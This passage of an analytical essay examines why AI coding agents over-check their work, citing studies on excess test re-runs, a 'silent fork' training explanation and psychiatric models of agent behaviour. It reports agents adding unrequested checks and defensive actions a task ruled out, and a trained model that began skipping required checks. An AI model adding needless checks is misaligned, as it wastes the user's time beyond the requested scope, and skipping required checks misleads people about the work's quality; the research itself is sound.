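An agent can have good reason to doubt its work even after a test passes. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared agents' own final tests with hidden tests of the same features. On average, agents' work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when their own tests had passed, and 47.9% when their own tests had failed. Repeating a test helps only if its result can vary. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the code is broken, and that an unreliable test always passes working code but also passes broken code half the time. One pass reduces the chance that the code is broken to 33%, and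 a second reduces it to 20%. If the test always gives the same result on the same code, a second pass adds nothing. An uncertain agent that plans well should therefore repeat unreliable tests more than reliable ones, and write a different test when it needs new evidence.

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on passed tests. The study gave agents 48 tasks in two versions, one that stated how much checking was required and one that left this to the agent. A rule-based program then identified excess checks, such as repeating a passed test or running tests outside the requested scope.

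| Model | Excess checking, amount stated | Excess checking, amount not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% |

A rigid habit should not largely disappear when the prompt states how much to check. The checking seems to reflect uncertainty about how much the user wanted, rather than doubt about the code. But an instruction could also override a habit, and training might reward thoroughness except where the user sets a limit. When the prompt stated no amount, the agent ran the project's whole test suite in about half of runs, which many programmers would consider prudent.

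*ParanoiaEval* (2026) tests certainty more closely by pairing coding tasks that differ only in the evidence that makes a defensive action unnecessary. Luo and colleagues report that frontier models took such actions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs when the task ruled them out. This suggests that uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. However, the benchmark also covers other precautions, such as making backups, so we can't tell from these figures why an agent repeats a passed test.

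### A cause missing from the list

Luo and colleagues propose a fifth explanation, in which training neither encourages nor discourages extra checks. Once the code is correct, the agent can submit it or test it again, and both lead to success. They call this a "silent fork". If training scores only the final result, both choices earn the same reward, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer either. This explains why extra checks persist, but not where they came from.

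Luo and colleagues tried to reduce excess checking in a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding an answer only if it succeeded without any excess checks. The rate of excess checking did not fall over 12 rounds of training. In 71% of the groups where the task didn't state an amount, every answer got the same reward, often because none was free of excess checks.

Such groups become more common as the number of silent forks grows. If the model chooses correctly half the time at each fork, 99% of groups of eight answers contain both successes and failures when there is one fork. With six forks, one answer in 64 earns the reward, and only 12% of groups contain both. A small penalty for each extra check might work better, because answers with different numbers of checks would then get different scores, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

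They instead trained the model on pairs of actions from the same point in a task, with one action preferred over the other. On the 48 test tasks, excess checking when no amount was stated fell from 70.3% to 58.9%. When they used the same number of pairs but placed those about excess checks at random points, it fell only to 67.7%. The improvement came mostly from fewer re-runs and fewer additional checks, while the rate of full-suite runs hardly changed.

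Training against excess checking can also make a model check too little. In an earlier version, Luo and colleagues trained only against excess checking, and the model began to skip required checks in up to 11.9% of test runs. They fixed this by adding examples in which the model had to run a required check before submitting. Treating every check as a compulsion would have missed that some checks are necessary.

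### Where psychiatry adds a prediction

The silent-fork result is a setback for the psychiatric approach. Ordinary reinforcement-learning analysis identified a cause that the original four did not cover, explained why one remedy failed and suggested a better one. An engineer who fully understood an agent's reward, algorithm and training data could in principle predict all of its behaviour without psychiatry, so the psychiatric model is useful only if it suggests something that engineers would otherwise overlook.

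Calling the boat addicted doesn't meet this standard, because the reward and discount factor already predict that it will circle and the label adds no new test or remedy. The same is true of calling a model anhedonic when all its answers get equal scores, or compulsive when it repeats text because it never learned the next step.

Exposure is a better example, but an engineer could have predicted its success from the fact that agents learn only from what they try. The useful idea came from the psychiatric model, but it wasn't a new principle.

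Redish and colleagues' theory that old learning can survive, tied to a separate situation, gives a more specific prediction. Suppose an agent learns to re-run tests in one coding tool and developers train it to stop in another. If the agent treats the tools as separate situations, the re-runs should return when it goes back to the first tool, and should be more frequent there than in an unfamiliar third tool. A general expectation that training will transfer poorly doesn't predict this difference between the first and third tools.

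Redish's model of cocaine also makes distinctive predictions, such as a preference that never stops growing, but ordinary AI training lacks the signal that would cause it. Psychiatric methods may be more useful for estimating how an AI model learns within a conversation, where engineers can't look up the learning rate.

### Whether anyone has tested these predictions

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a reward-learning model of a psychiatric disorder predicts a language-model agent's failures, or the right remedies, better than ordinary analysis. The slot-machine experiments looked for addiction-like behaviour without comparing the two approaches, and the exposure experiments used simple agents in grid worlds, not language models.

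The closest study is probably Milano and Marocco (2026), *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*. They trained models to choose withdrawn or suspicious responses to everyday situations, using 1,000 examples for each disorder. The models answered only with the number of their choice, so they were not trained to write in a depressed or paranoid way. Milano and Marocco then measured how likely the models were to give unhealthy answers to psychiatric questionnaires. The results below are for the models based on Qwen-2.5-14B.

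| Training choices | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Generally negative | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Training on one kind of unhealthy choice therefore had a fairly specific effect, whereas training on generally negative choices raised both scores. But the models were trained on examples of symptoms, not by altering their reward or learning rate. Milano and Marocco did not test a treatment and left open whether further training could reverse the effects. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested a different theory, in which a disorder is a network of connected symptoms.

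To compare the scheme directly with the symptom manual, developers could build 20 agents that all re-run passed tests, five for each of the four original causes. One team, not told the causes, would use the scheme to diagnose each agent and apply the matching remedy. If it guessed, it would have a 1.4% chance of getting at least ten diagnoses right. A second team using only the symptom manual would have to give all 20 agents the same label. If it also gave them all the same remedy, that remedy would match the cause in five agents.

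That experiment would favour the classification by mechanism, because the developers would have taken the causes from its list. A fairer trial would also include failures that arose in ordinary training, some with causes not on the list. Researchers would randomly assign each agent either the remedy for its diagnosed problem or a different one, then compare how many in each group improved without losing the ability to make necessary checks.
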